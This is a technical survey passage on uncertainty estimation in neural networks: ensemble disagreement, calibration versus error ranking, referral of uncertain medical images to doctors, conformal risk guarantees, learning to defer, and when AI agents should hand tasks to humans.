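If larger networks' predictions are closer to the truth, they should also be closer to each other, so low disagreement is not always a fault. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) provide the best evidence for this view in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They compared separately trained language models of similar size and measured disagreement by how much averaging their predictions lowered the loss. The avoidable loss that remains after averaging is error that the models share, which disagreement cannot reveal.

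Disagreement and shared error both shrank as models grew, but shared error shrank faster. For pairs of Qwen models, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces disagreement by 24% and shared error by 47%. If disagreement accounted for 20% of the avoidable loss before the increase, it would account for about 26% afterwards.

These shares depend on an uncertain estimate of how much loss is unavoidable. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between each prediction and that of a fixed reference model, usually a much larger one. Among the larger public models, disagreement predicted this distance better than entropy did. So although disagreement shrank, it became a better guide to the models' avoidable error, at least where the reference model did not make the same mistakes.

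This result applies to models trained separately from the start, which few organisations can afford. Two models that shared the first half of their training lost about 63% of the disagreement. Many Bayesian methods for language models train small additions to one shared model. LoRA ensembles, which work this way, had a quarter to half as much disagreement as fully trained branches from the same starting point. Penalising models for agreeing made each one worse, which largely cancelled the extra benefit of averaging them.

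Some of the apparent collapse may also come from how researchers measure disagreement. If one network's raw score for disease is 5 above its score for health, and another's is 10 above, their probabilities of disease are 0.993 and 0.99995, so the mutual information is almost zero despite the large difference in raw scores. *Logit Disagreement* (Raina, 2025) found that disagreement in the raw scores detected foreign images better than mutual information in several experiments, and about as well as total entropy. But in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025), mutual information was the best of the epistemic measures tested for detecting foreign images on ImageNet and two smaller datasets.

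Telling justified agreement from collapse requires labels for the unfamiliar cases. Suppose ten large networks all give a 0.95 probability of disease to a group of photographs from a new camera. The agreement is justified if 95% of those patients have the disease, but if only 70% do, the networks share an error. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) compared predictions with labels in this way for networks that process linked data. Under distribution shift, errors grew but the networks still agreed, and averaging them improved the negative log-likelihood by less than 3%. On one dataset, a Gaussian process with much more epistemic uncertainty scored better, which suggests that the networks agreed too much.

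Checking calibration alone can miss a loss of disagreement between models. In Young's example, a hidden fact determines whether the probability of a positive label in a new region is 0.9 or 0.1, and the available data contain no information about that fact. Young trained ensembles of eight networks on this problem, and theory predicts that every network will learn to predict 0.5. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats, while the true epistemic uncertainty remained 0.368 nats.

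A prediction of 0.5 is well calibrated here, and Chow's rule would correctly refer the case. But near-zero disagreement between models makes the uncertainty look like pure noise, so a clinic might see no point in collecting more labels. In fact, ten labelled cases from the new region would reduce the epistemic uncertainty to at most 0.006 nats on average.

To check whether the networks' agreement was justified, the clinic could label a sample of photographs from the new camera, retrain the networks on half of them and test on the rest. A large improvement would mean that the networks had agreed without having learned something the new photographs could teach them. A lack of improvement would suggest that their agreement was justified, but less conclusively, because the sample might be too small or the networks might be unable to learn the difference.

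## Whether the uncertainty picks out the errors

Labelled photographs from a new camera also allow a more direct test than comparing networks. The clinic can run its program on them and count how many of the wrong diagnoses the program would have sent to the doctor.

Whether the program passes this test depends partly on how the clinic chooses which photographs to refer to a doctor. If the doctor has time to review 20% of them, the program's mistakes only have to fall among its least confident 20%, and the exact confidence values don't matter. If the clinic refers every photograph with a confidence below 0.9, the values also matter, because an overconfident program would refer too few.

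### Ordering and calibration

A program can be good at calibration and bad at picking out its errors, or the reverse. Suppose two programs make the same ten diagnoses from photographs, seven of them right and three wrong. The first gives five diagnoses a confidence of 0.8, and four of those are right. It gives the other five 0.6, and three of those are right. It is perfectly calibrated, but there are errors at both confidence levels. The second gives 0.99 to the seven correct diagnoses and 0.95 to the three wrong ones, which separates them completely. But it is badly overconfident, because its average confidence is 0.98 and its accuracy is 0.7.

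| Referral policy | Errors of the calibrated program | Errors of the overconfident program |
|---|---|---|
| Refer nobody | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Refer the five least confident | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Refer everything below 0.9 | No automatic answers | 3 of 10 |

The overconfident program is better for a clinic that refers a fixed share of its patients, but dangerous for one that uses a fixed confidence threshold. It is also easier to repair, because the clinic could use some labelled cases to lower the confidence figures while keeping their order. This would not help the calibrated program, because a rule based only on confidence cannot separate two photographs that both have a confidence of 0.8.

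Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, work out when confidence gives the best possible order. They treat referral as a choice between two hypotheses, that the diagnosis is right and that it is wrong. A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies the best score for a photograph x as the ratio p(x | right) / p(x | wrong). Among all rules that refer the same share of correct diagnoses, a threshold on this ratio lets the fewest wrong ones through. By Bayes' rule,

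p(x | right) / p(x | wrong) = [r(x) / (1 − r(x))] × [(1 − a) / a]

where r(x) is the probability that the diagnosis of x is right and a is the overall accuracy. The second factor is the same for every photograph, so ranking by r(x) is optimal. The confidence in the top class is therefore an ideal score if it equals r(x) for each photograph separately. That is a much stronger demand than a low expected calibration error, which is only an average over many photographs.

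The calibrated program was wrong about one of the five photographs it gave 0.8 confidence, and whether it ranked its cases badly depends on the reason for that error. If the five looked alike and one in five such patients turns out differently by chance, no program could have done better. But a better program would have ranked the misclassified photograph lower if it had a visible smear.

### The distance from perfect referral

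*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) compares real systems with an oracle that refers every wrong diagnosis before any correct one. If a system's accuracy on all cases is a and its coverage (the fraction of cases it answers) is c, the oracle's accuracy on the cases it answers is a/c, or 1 when c is below a. The selective classification gap is the oracle's accuracy minus the real system's accuracy at the same coverage.

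Suppose a program would get 120 of 1,000 photographs wrong if it answered them all, but it refers 80. The oracle would refer 80 errors, leaving 40 among the 920 answers, for an accuracy of 95.7%. If the program's 80 referrals include only 30 errors, 90 remain and its accuracy is 90.2%, about 5.4 percentage points lower.

Rabanser traces this gap to five sources: noise in the labels, which no score can predict; a model too crude to represent the true probabilities; cases ranked in the wrong order; a finite sample, which makes the measured curve inexact; and practical problems such as distribution shift. Calibration alone cannot remove the ranking error, as the ten photographs illustrate.

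For a single network with two classes, output temperature scaling cannot narrow the gap because it doesn't change the order of the cases. Changing the posterior temperature can reorder them, which can narrow or widen the gap. Neither method can reduce the part of the gap due to label noise.

### Referral on photographs from another country

The most thorough test of referral with Bayesian networks is the RETINA benchmark, which Band and colleagues built from two public collections of retina photographs. They trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on 35,126 photographs from the United States, then tested it on 42,670 more from the same collection and 2,929 from India. The Indian photographs were noticeably noisier and came from different equipment and a different population.

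The comparison covered six ways of training the network, including the MAP estimate, dropout, mean-field variational inference, radial variational inference and a rank-1 method. Radial variational inference changes how the mean-field method samples weights during training, to make the training signal less noisy. The rank-1 method learns a distribution over only a small set of numbers that rescale each weight matrix, so it needs far fewer extra parameters.

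The sixth was function-space variational inference. In *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023) compare the approximation with the prior through the networks' predictions instead of their weights. They use both the training inputs and an extra set of inputs, which lets the designer ask explicitly for high uncertainty away from the training data.

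Band and colleagues also combined three networks of each kind into an ensemble; three MAP networks make an ordinary deep ensemble. They trained each method from six random seeds, used five sampled networks per model for each prediction, and ranked photographs by total uncertainty. The average accuracies below are for the photographs the program kept when it referred none, 50% or 70% of them. The last two columns, calculated from these averages, give the share of all wrong diagnoses in the referred half. Referring half the photographs at random would catch 50% of the errors.

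| Method | US accuracy at 0 / 50 / 70% referred | India accuracy at 0 / 50 / 70% referred | Errors caught, US | Errors caught, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 88.6 / 95.9 / 96.5 | 86.2 / 87.6 / 85.4 | 82% | 55% |
| Mean-field | 85.7 / 94.5 / 95.9 | 84.1 / 92.1 / 92.7 | 81% | 75% |
| Radial | 74.2 / 81.8 / 83.8 | 71.8 / 81.5 / 85.9 | 65% | 67% |
| Function-space | 89.8 / 96.4 / 97.2 | 87.6 / 90.7 / 89.8 | 82% | 63% |
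| Dropout | 90.9 / 97.4 / 98.1 | 86.8 / 88.1 / 88.2 | 86% | 55% |
| Rank-1 | 87.7 / 95.3 / 96.4 | 86.2 / 91.4 / 89.5 | 81% | 69% |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3 / 97.2 / 97.9 | 87.5 / 92.4 / 90.1 | 86% | 70% |
| Mean-field ensemble | 87.8 / 95.4 / 96.7 | 87.0 / 93.7 / 94.0 | 81% | 76% |
| Radial ensemble | 74.2 / 83.4 / 85.9 | 69.0 / 79.8 / 86.7 | 68% | 67% |
| Function-space ensemble | 90.6 / 97.1 / 97.8 | 88.9 / 91.1 / 89.8 | 85% | 60% |
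| Dropout ensemble | 91.6 / 97.8 / 98.4 | 87.6 / 88.0 / 87.7 | 87% | 52% |
| Rank-1 ensemble | 89.3 / 96.9 / 97.6 | 88.3 / 93.5 / 93.8 | 86% | 72% |

On American photographs, the dropout ensemble was the best method by every measure in the table. On Indian ones, its referrals were hardly better than random. The MAP network did even worse at the higher referral rate. With 70% of the photographs referred to a doctor, it was less accurate on the rest than on the full set.

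The clinic could not have seen the problem in the usual test scores. Britain's National Health Service requires such programs to detect at least 85% of diseased eyes and clear at least 80% of healthy ones. Only the dropout methods met this standard on American photographs, but nearly every method met it on Indian ones. The AUC, the probability that a diseased eye gets a higher disease score than a healthy one, was also higher on the Indian photographs.

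When Band and colleagues recomputed the AUC on the photographs left after referral, it fell sharply for most methods. For the MAP network, it went from 0.92 with no referrals to 0.55 with 70% referred. Accuracy can stay high while the AUC falls if the remaining errors are confident ones. Suppose referral leaves 100 photographs, all confidently declared healthy, and ten of the patients are sick. Accuracy is 90%, but the scores barely separate the sick from the healthy, so the AUC is close to 0.5. A screening clinic most wants to avoid these errors, because no doctor will see those patients.

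Band and colleagues conclude that, for most methods, referring Indian photographs by uncertainty is no better than referring them at random. That is fair for dropout but too harsh for some other methods if the aim is to catch wrong diagnoses. Referring half the photographs caught 75% of the mean-field network's errors, and its AUC rose slightly, from 0.91 to 0.94.

On real data, a better-calibrated method can be worse at ranking its predictions by how likely they are to be wrong. On the Indian photographs, the expected calibration error was 0.09 for dropout and 0.13 for the mean-field network, so a clinic that chose between them by calibration would have picked dropout, whose uncertainty was far worse at identifying errors.

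A fixed threshold that referred 20% of patients in the United States would probably have referred a smaller share in India, where the networks made more mistakes. With both the MAP and dropout networks, a random Indian photograph had higher uncertainty than a random American one in only 38% of pairs.

Band and colleagues tempered the mean-field posterior by down-weighting the Kullback–Leibler term, which amounts to likelihood tempering, but they did not compare temperatures. They also weighted the rarer class more heavily in the likelihood and let the prior's mean follow the posterior's, so the result would not have been an ordinary posterior even at T = 1. The benchmark shows that a tempered posterior's uncertainty can still rank predictions usefully under a real shift, but not whether tempering helped.

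They chose all these settings using American photographs. When they chose the settings again using a score that included 733 labelled Indian photographs, accuracy on the Indian test set rose and referral improved it by more than before, although they had trained no network on Indian images. A clinic could presumably choose T the same way.

### Unfamiliar cases and wrong answers

In a second experiment, Band and colleagues trained on 33,545 photographs showing at most moderate disease and tested on 3,524 showing severe or advanced disease. Every patient in this test set is sick, so every error is a missed case. The last column gives the AUC for using uncertainty to distinguish these photographs from photographs like those used in training.

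| Method | Accuracy at 0 / 50 / 70% referred | Errors caught at 50% | AUC for detecting severe cases as unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 86.4 / 99.5 / 100.0 | 98% | 0.35 |
| MAP estimate | 74.4 / 93.2 / 98.6 | 87% | 0.44 |
| Function-space | 68.6 / 88.5 / 99.6 | 82% | 0.49 |
| Mean-field | 71.5 / 86.7 / 94.1 | 77% | 0.51 |
| Rank-1 | 67.5 / 82.6 / 92.7 | 73% | 0.55 |
| Radial | 52.0 / 59.3 / 63.9 | 58% | 0.67 |

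Ensembles changed the accuracies by less than four points. Referral worked much better here than in India, and dropout went from one of the worst methods at catching errors to the best. The mean-field network did worse than the MAP estimate, so having a posterior over the weights did not by itself help. The mean-field, MAP and rank-1 networks each missed some cases with very low uncertainty.

The last two columns rank the methods in exactly opposite orders. The radial method was the best at flagging severe cases as unfamiliar and the worst at identifying its own errors among them. This makes sense because severe disease has the same signs as moderate disease, but more pronounced. A network that has learned those signs well classifies severe cases confidently and correctly, while one that has learned them poorly is uncertain about all severe cases, including those it gets right. Tests that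 reward uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, as many in the literature do, can therefore favour the wrong network for a clinic that wants to catch errors.

Even detecting unfamiliar patients is hard. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, trained networks to predict deaths in intensive care from two large American databases. They then multiplied one randomly chosen measurement by up to 10,000, as a faulty device might. Most networks became more confident, and their uncertainty was worse than guessing at detecting the altered records. The networks included ordinary ones, dropout networks and deep ensembles.

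A variational Bayesian network was one of the few exceptions, but it was by far the worst at predicting death, with an AUC of about 0.63 compared with 0.85 for an ordinary network. When Ulmer and colleagues left a realistic group of patients out of training, such as those with epilepsy or kidney failure, nearly every method failed to detect that group when it appeared. Newborns were the exception, and they differed from the other patients on more measurements than any other group did.

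### Using the posterior's spread in one pass

The networks in RETINA had about 25 million weights, and averaging even five sampled networks multiplies the computation needed for each prediction. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar average from a single pass through larger models. The method starts from a variational posterior fitted with IVON, a training algorithm that learns a mean and a variance for every weight with about as much computation as ordinary training.

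The way to use such a posterior with the least computation is to set each weight to its mean and ignore the variances. Wieczorek and colleagues instead treat the weights as random and calculate the mean and variance of each unit's output, layer by layer. If a weight has mean 2 and variance 0.25 and its input is exactly 3, its contribution has mean 6 and variance 0.25 × 3² = 2.25.

At the next ReLU, which outputs zero for negative sums, the variance of the sum starts to affect the mean output. If the sum has mean 0 and variance 1, the ReLU outputs 0 with average weights, but its average output over random weights is 0.40. An earlier one-pass method ignored this effect, so its mean predictions matched the average-weight network's until the last layer, and it was no better than that network at choosing which cases to answer.

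One of the tests, NLVR2, asks whether a sentence about a pair of photographs is true. Wieczorek and colleagues measured the largest share of questions that the model could answer with an error rate of at most 1%:

| Use of the posterior | Accuracy | Calibration error | Share answered at 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weights only | 83.4% | 0.059 | 17.1% |
| Mean weights with output scaling | 83.4% | 0.012 | 17.1% |
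| Average of four sampled networks | 83.1% | 0.039 | 21.8% |
| One pass with variances | 83.8% | 0.013 | 23.5% |

Output scaling cut the calibration error by four fifths but did not improve abstention, which it cannot do when there are only two possible answers. Averaging four sampled networks left more than three times as much calibration error as output scaling, but allowed the model to answer more questions safely. The figures in the last column have standard errors of one to two points, so it is uncertain whether the one-pass method is better than sampling.

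The benefit also varied between tasks. On CIFAR-100, the network answered 52.8% of images at 1% error with mean weights and 56.9% with the one-pass method. On ImageNet, it answered 23.7% and 23.8%, and averaging four sampled networks gave a slightly lower share than either.

These comparisons all use one fixed posterior per model, but part of the method resembles a temperature adjustment. Errors build up as the variances pass through the layers, so Wieczorek and colleagues multiply the variance at several points by factors fitted to held-out data. A factor below 1 narrows the distribution, much as lowering the temperature does.

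On average across six benchmarks, the model without these factors could answer 27.3% of cases at 1% error and had a calibration error of 0.041. A single factor at the output nearly halved the calibration error, to 0.022, but did not increase the share answered, which was 26.4%. Separate factors inside the network gave the same calibration error and raised the share to 28.7%.

Changing the size of the posterior's spread, and where in the network it enters, can therefore improve the ranking of cases by uncertainty. But in these comparisons the factors were fitted and tested on the same kind of data, so the improvement may not carry over to images from a new camera.

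### When most predictions are wrong

Distribution shift can also make a sensible referral policy useless. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 large image models, half of them trained on satellite or aerial pictures. They kept each model fixed and trained a linear classifier on its output for four tasks, such as identifying land use. They then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

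The referral test used the classifiers' ordinary confidence, so it involved no Bayesian posterior or posterior temperature. On clean images, leaving out the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy. As the corruption grew, the gain shrank to about zero, and for a few models it became slightly negative.

This result sounds worse for confidence than it is, because even an oracle gains little from abstaining on 10% of cases when most predictions are wrong. At 90% coverage, its accuracy is a/0.9, so the largest possible gain is a/9. A better measure is the excess area under the risk–coverage curve, which is zero for perfect ordering and −a ln a for random ordering. The second and fourth columns below are from Lehmann and colleagues, and the other two follow from the accuracy:

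| Test images | Accuracy | Largest possible gain | Excess area | Excess area if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 9.3 points | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| Heaviest motion blur | 47% | 5.2 points | 0.148 | 0.35 |
| Moderate cloud | 34% | 3.8 points | 0.187 | 0.37 |
| Heaviest cloud | 15% | 1.7 points | 0.201 | 0.28 |

The excess area was about a quarter of the random value on clean images, half under moderate cloud and 70% under the heaviest cloud. These fractions are rough, and probably too low, because the accuracies are averages over very different models. Under the heaviest cloud, confidence still contained some information about which predictions were wrong, but much less than on clean images, and referring 10% of the images could hardly have helped anyway. A system that is wrong about 85% of images should stop answering altogether, which requires detecting the shift itself.

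Lehmann and colleagues looked for such a signal inside the models. They counted wrong predictions made with confidence above 0.9 on images whose internal representation had moved further than usual from that of the clean version. These made up 9.9% of test cases on average. Confidence stayed high in these cases despite the shift, which suggests monitoring the representation directly.

Heng and Soh propose scores that compare a new image's distance from training images the classifier got right with its distance from those it got wrong. In their tests on shifted images and text, these scores were better than existing ones for choosing which cases to answer. They don't require a posterior over the weights.

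### Errors in the right order on the wrong scale

Larger uncertainty can still go with larger errors under distribution shift. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. Each method had to give intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time. The test cases were either similar to the training data, moderately shifted, or well outside it. In the last group, for example, methods trained on concrete up to 28 days old had to predict the strength of older concrete.

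| Method | Similar data | Moderate shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field Bayesian network | 96% | 90% | 54% |
| Dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% |

The figures are the shares of true values that fell inside the intervals. Under severe shift, a fixed rule such as "accept the prediction if the interval is narrow enough" would have let through many bad predictions. The deep ensemble's networks still disagreed more where its errors were larger, which made its intervals wider there, but not wide enough. The median rank correlation between interval width and error was 0.65 across the datasets.

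An engineer who sends a fixed share of cases for physical testing could still use that ensemble. If the intervals are four times too narrow everywhere, multiplying them by four corrects their width without changing which cases rank as most uncertain. Lawal and colleagues point out that measurements from the new conditions could be used to estimate this factor, but they did not test whether a factor fitted to the old data would work.

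Only one of the 12 methods, which is not Bayesian, could decline to answer. It weights past cases by how closely they resemble the new conditions, and abstains when too few are relevant. Under severe shift it abstained on 85% of cases on average. On the concrete data it answered 3% of cases, and its intervals contained the true value in only 67% of those. Its low coverage realistically reflects how little past data can support when conditions change this much.

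The mean-field network was a true Bayesian approximation, with 100 sampled networks per prediction. Lawal and colleagues tuned the width of its prior and other settings, but not a posterior temperature. Across eight methods, settings that improved the score on held-out familiar data also tended to improve it on similar test data (rank correlation 0.33) and moderately shifted test data (0.40). Under severe shift the correlation was 0.04, so tuning was about as likely to hurt as to help. A temperature chosen on the same held-out data could easily have the same problem.

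### What temperature could do to the order

None of these studies measures selective risk at several posterior temperatures under shift, so they provide only indirect evidence about cooling. A simple calculation shows what such an experiment would need to determine.

In the earlier example of the doctor and the two photographs, weight settings A and B disagree on the first photograph, and cooling to T = 1/10 raises its confidence from 0.75 to 0.95, above the second photograph's, which stays at 0.8. Suppose the clinic receives many such pairs, the doctor has time for one photograph in each, and diagnoses of photographs like the second are wrong 20% of the time.

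At T = 1, the doctor sees the disputed photograph and the program diagnoses the other, so its error rate is 20%. At T = 1/10 the doctor sees the second photograph, and the program's error rate is whatever share of the disputed photographs it gets wrong:

| Disputed photographs misdiagnosed | Error rate at T = 1 | Error rate at T = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 5% |
| 25% | 20% | 25% |

Cooling helps if disagreement between the weight settings is mostly harmless, and hurts if it marks real errors. The disagreement could be mostly harmless on the clinic's usual photographs but mark real errors on those from a new camera. In that case, tuning T on the usual photographs would lead the clinic to choose the cold posterior, and it would refer the wrong patients once the new camera arrived.

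A clinic could settle this for its own program by measuring the error rate on the photographs it keeps, at the doctor's actual capacity, for several values of T. This requires labelled photographs from the new camera. If the clinic had as many as the Indian test set, referred half of them and found an error rate of about 8% on the rest, the standard error would be about 0.7 percentage points, small enough to detect a difference like the one in the table. With 300 photographs, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, and the clinic might be unable to tell a good temperature from a mildly harmful one.

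## When uncertainty justifies deferring to a human or refusing to act

A low error rate on the photographs a program keeps does not tell a clinic whether referring the others did any good. That depends on what the doctor makes of them and on whether the patients can safely wait. The full argument for relying on an uncertainty score has four premises:

- The score is high on the cases that the system would get wrong, in the data it meets in use.
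- A threshold chosen beforehand still gives an acceptable error rate on those data.
- The human does better than the system on the referred cases and has time for them.
- Abstaining leads to a safe state.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false. The evidence that errors can be identified from uncertainty scores is mixed. On the Indian retina photographs, referrals based on some methods were much better than chance, while referrals based on others were hardly better than chance. The other three premises depend more on the setting than on the posterior, and they can be false even when the score ranks errors well.

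### What a risk bound guarantees

Suppose the clinic fixes its network, temperature and threshold, then runs the program on newly labelled photographs until it has accepted 300 of them. All 300 diagnoses turn out to be right. If the true error rate on accepted photographs were r, the probability of this result would be

(1 − r)^300

which is about 5% when r is 1%. The clinic can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. With three errors among the 300, the limit would be about 2.6%.

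The bound is calculated from the number of errors, whatever the score means, so it is as valid for a cold posterior as for an ordinary one. This is a good answer to the worry that a tuned posterior no longer represents anyone's beliefs. But the clinic has to fix the temperature before it looks at the 300 photographs. If it tries ten temperatures and keeps one that gave no errors, it has had ten chances to get that result by luck, and the bound rises to about 1.8%.

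Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, chooses the threshold and provides the guarantee in one step. As Lawal and colleagues explain, it limits the expected value of any bounded loss that can only fall as the threshold gets stricter. A suitable loss here is 1 if the program gives a wrong diagnosis and 0 if it gives a right one or refers the patient. To keep the expected loss at or below 2% with 999 calibration photographs, the clinic picks the loosest threshold at which

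(wrong automatic diagnoses + 1) / 1,000 ≤ 0.02

so it can accept up to 19 wrong diagnoses. The guarantee covers the share of all patients who get a wrong automatic diagnosis. If the program answers only half of the cases, up to 4% of its answers could be wrong. It is also an average over possible calibration sets, whereas the bound from 300 photographs holds with a stated confidence.

Both methods need the new cases to resemble the calibration cases. Conformal risk control formally requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their joint probability. A new camera breaks this condition. In Lawal and colleagues' engineering tests, conformal methods with a 95% coverage target covered at least 94.6% of true values on every dataset when the data were familiar. Under severe shift, average coverage was between 40% and 75% for all 11 methods that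 always gave an answer, conformal or not, with no consistent ranking among them.

The doctor can also break the condition. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) studies a system in which an expert lists the possible diagnoses, and software removes unlikely ones and adds any the expert may have missed. Over time, the expert may learn where the software is strong and start writing longer or shorter lists. The calibration data would then no longer match how the expert works.

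One remedy for changing data is to adjust the thresholds after every case. Suppose the software may drop the correct diagnosis from the expert's list in at most 5% of cases, and the step size is 0.1. Each such mistake then loosens the threshold by 0.095, and each success tightens it by 0.005. These changes cancel out when one case in 20 is a mistake. The method makes no assumption about how the data change, but it needs the true diagnosis after each case. A clinic that sends only doubtful photographs to a doctor never learns which of the others the software got wrong. To use a method like this, the clinic would also have to let a doctor check a random sample of the accepted photographs.

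### When the doctor can be wrong

Chow's rule gives every referral the same cost, as if the doctor were equally good at all cases. A more realistic version keeps the loss of an error at 1, whoever makes it, and adds a small cost for the doctor's time, say 0.02. Referring a photograph then has a lower expected loss when

doctor's probability of error + 0.02 < program's probability of error

Three invented photographs show how much this changes:

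| Photograph | Program's probability of error | Doctor's probability of error | Loss avoided by referring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly blurred | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.07 |
| Unusual lesion | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Faint early signs | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

A program that refers its least confident case to the doctor would send the blurred photograph, the only one on which the doctor does worse. That photograph should be retaken instead. If the doctor has time for only one case, the program should refer the unusual lesion.

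The example also suggests separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty when deciding whether to call a doctor. Blur hampers the doctor as much as the program, but the doctor may well recognise a lesion that was missing from the training data. Disagreement between posterior samples, which reflects epistemic uncertainty, could therefore be a better reason to call a doctor than total uncertainty. Cooling the posterior would weaken that signal, because it reduces the disagreement but not the uncertainty caused by noise.

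When a doctor's time is limited, reviewing one photograph can mean not reviewing another. Suppose a doctor can review 200 photographs a day and a new camera raises the number that qualify for referral from 200 to 400. The clinic would do better to raise the threshold for referral until only the 200 most useful referrals qualify than to let the doctor rush through all 400. Rushing would increase the doctor's error rate, and some referrals would stop being worthwhile.

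### Learning to defer

The clinic has to estimate both error probabilities. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains the program with the doctor's record in view. As Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, set it out, the method learns a predictor and a rule r(x), which is 1 for cases to defer and 0 for the rest. It minimises the average of

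(1 − r(x)) × program's loss + r(x) × (human's loss + cost of asking)

The training data for a system that learns when to defer to a human must include the human's decisions as well as the correct labels. Lin and colleagues note that some common ways of training such a system from confidence scores can miss the best solution even with unlimited data. Mozannar and Sontag fixed this in 2020 by treating "defer" as an extra class alongside the diagnoses.

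A good predictive distribution can be used to estimate the program's expected loss, which is one side of the comparison with the doctor. Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, compared two ways of estimating a classifier's expected loss on each CIFAR-10 image. The first calculates it from estimated class probabilities, and the second uses a network trained to predict the loss directly. For a weak classifier with an average loss of 1.30, the best estimates were off by an average of 0.28 with the first method and 1.09 with the second. But a posterior over the program's weights contains no information about the doctor, whatever its temperature.

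Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove that a rule of this kind is optimal only if its estimates are fine enough to separate the cases where the human is better from those where the model is better. Suppose the doctor is right about 95% of patients with a long medical history and 65% of the others, the two groups are equally large, and the program is right about 85% of each. Estimating the doctor's accuracy at 80% for every patient is perfectly calibrated, because the doctor is right 80% of the time overall. But the program would then never defer, and the team would be right 85% of the time. Deferring only the patients with a long history would raise this to 90%.

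If the software does not have access to the medical history, no rule based on the photograph can find those patients, and the five points are lost. This limitation is serious because, as Nalisnick and colleagues point out, extra information is what lets a human beat the best possible model of the photograph. They also observe that a rule detailed enough to track everything the human knows might be able to replace the human.

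### Advice that counts the evidence twice

The clinic must also decide whether the doctor should see the program's diagnosis. Suppose the program gives a 0.8 probability of disease, and a doctor who is right 80% of the time also diagnoses disease. If their judgements come from separate evidence, their odds of 4 to 1 multiply to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. If the program has used all the relevant information in the photograph and the doctor has looked only at the same photograph, the probability is still 0.8.

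Nalisnick and colleagues tested whether better calibration improves predictions that combine a classifier with a human, using 28,997 image labels from 145 people. They varied the classifier's calibration with output temperature scaling, then combined its probabilities with a human label using a formula that assumes the person and the classifier use separate evidence. The best-calibrated classifier never gave the best combined predictions. In a second test, on skin lesions, the simulated humans saw only facts such as the patient's age, and the classifier saw only the image. Better calibration did improve the combined predictions in that test. A temperature that suits a classifier working alone may therefore not suit one that advises a doctor looking at the same image.

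People seem prone to this kind of double counting. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats advice as independent of what they already know. When the advice overlaps little with the person's knowledge, it helps. With moderate overlap, weak software makes the person's decisions worse and only stronger software improves them. With high overlap, it is best to use only the human or only the software, whichever is better. The model is theoretical, but it gives a reason to hide the program's diagnosis until the doctor has recorded a first opinion.

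Experiments confirm that people often fail to correct software's mistakes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave participants visual puzzles with predicted answers that were right 60% of the time. When the prediction was wrong, participants found the right answer in only 16% to 38% of cases, depending on what else they saw. On logic questions from a law school entrance test, the range was 28% to 48%.

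For the puzzles, the researchers also calculated how accurate the answers would have been if the software had decided whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart and the participant had decided the rest. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when the same participants made every decision. This supports dividing decisions between software and people, but it comes from reanalysing the answers of 20 people who had seen the software's predictions. Unaided participants solved only 25% of the puzzles, so they don't represent doctors well. On the logic questions, people who saw explanations written by a language model reached 72.5% accuracy, higher than the model alone.

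### The right moment to interrupt

A robot or a software agent takes many steps in a row, so it also has to choose when to ask for help. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small language model proposes each step, and a larger one takes over whenever the small model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Lin and colleagues explain why the moment uncertainty crosses a threshold may not be the best time to ask. An agent clearing disk space might be only slightly unsure which folder to delete, then very unsure afterwards whether it deleted the right one. By then a human can no longer help, so the agent should have asked before the irreversible step.

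Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how often a high risk of failure justifies handing over. They replayed language-model agents to the same point in simulated household tasks, then tried continuing, handing over to an expert program and quitting. Among situations with a predicted failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%. When quitting was best, the task could usually no longer be completed, so handing over would have wasted the expert's time.

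Recalibration cut the calibration error of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 but left the quality of the decisions unchanged, because it changes the scores without changing their order. Training the same kind of predictor to estimate the value of handing over, instead of the risk of failure, reduced the average loss relative to the best action in hindsight from 0.51 to 0.09.

The improvement held in a more realistic test on 300 new tasks, where a stronger language model replaced the expert program. A controller trained on the results of interventions handed over 35% of the tasks and succeeded on 45%, while a controller triggered by predicted failure handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, so the advantage depends on how much the benefit of help varies between cases with the same risk.

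*ReDAct* and Zhang and colleagues used models as helpers, but the same reasoning applies to human helpers. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains a robot to alert its operator when the robot cannot progress alone and help is likely to be useful, which avoids some needless interruptions.

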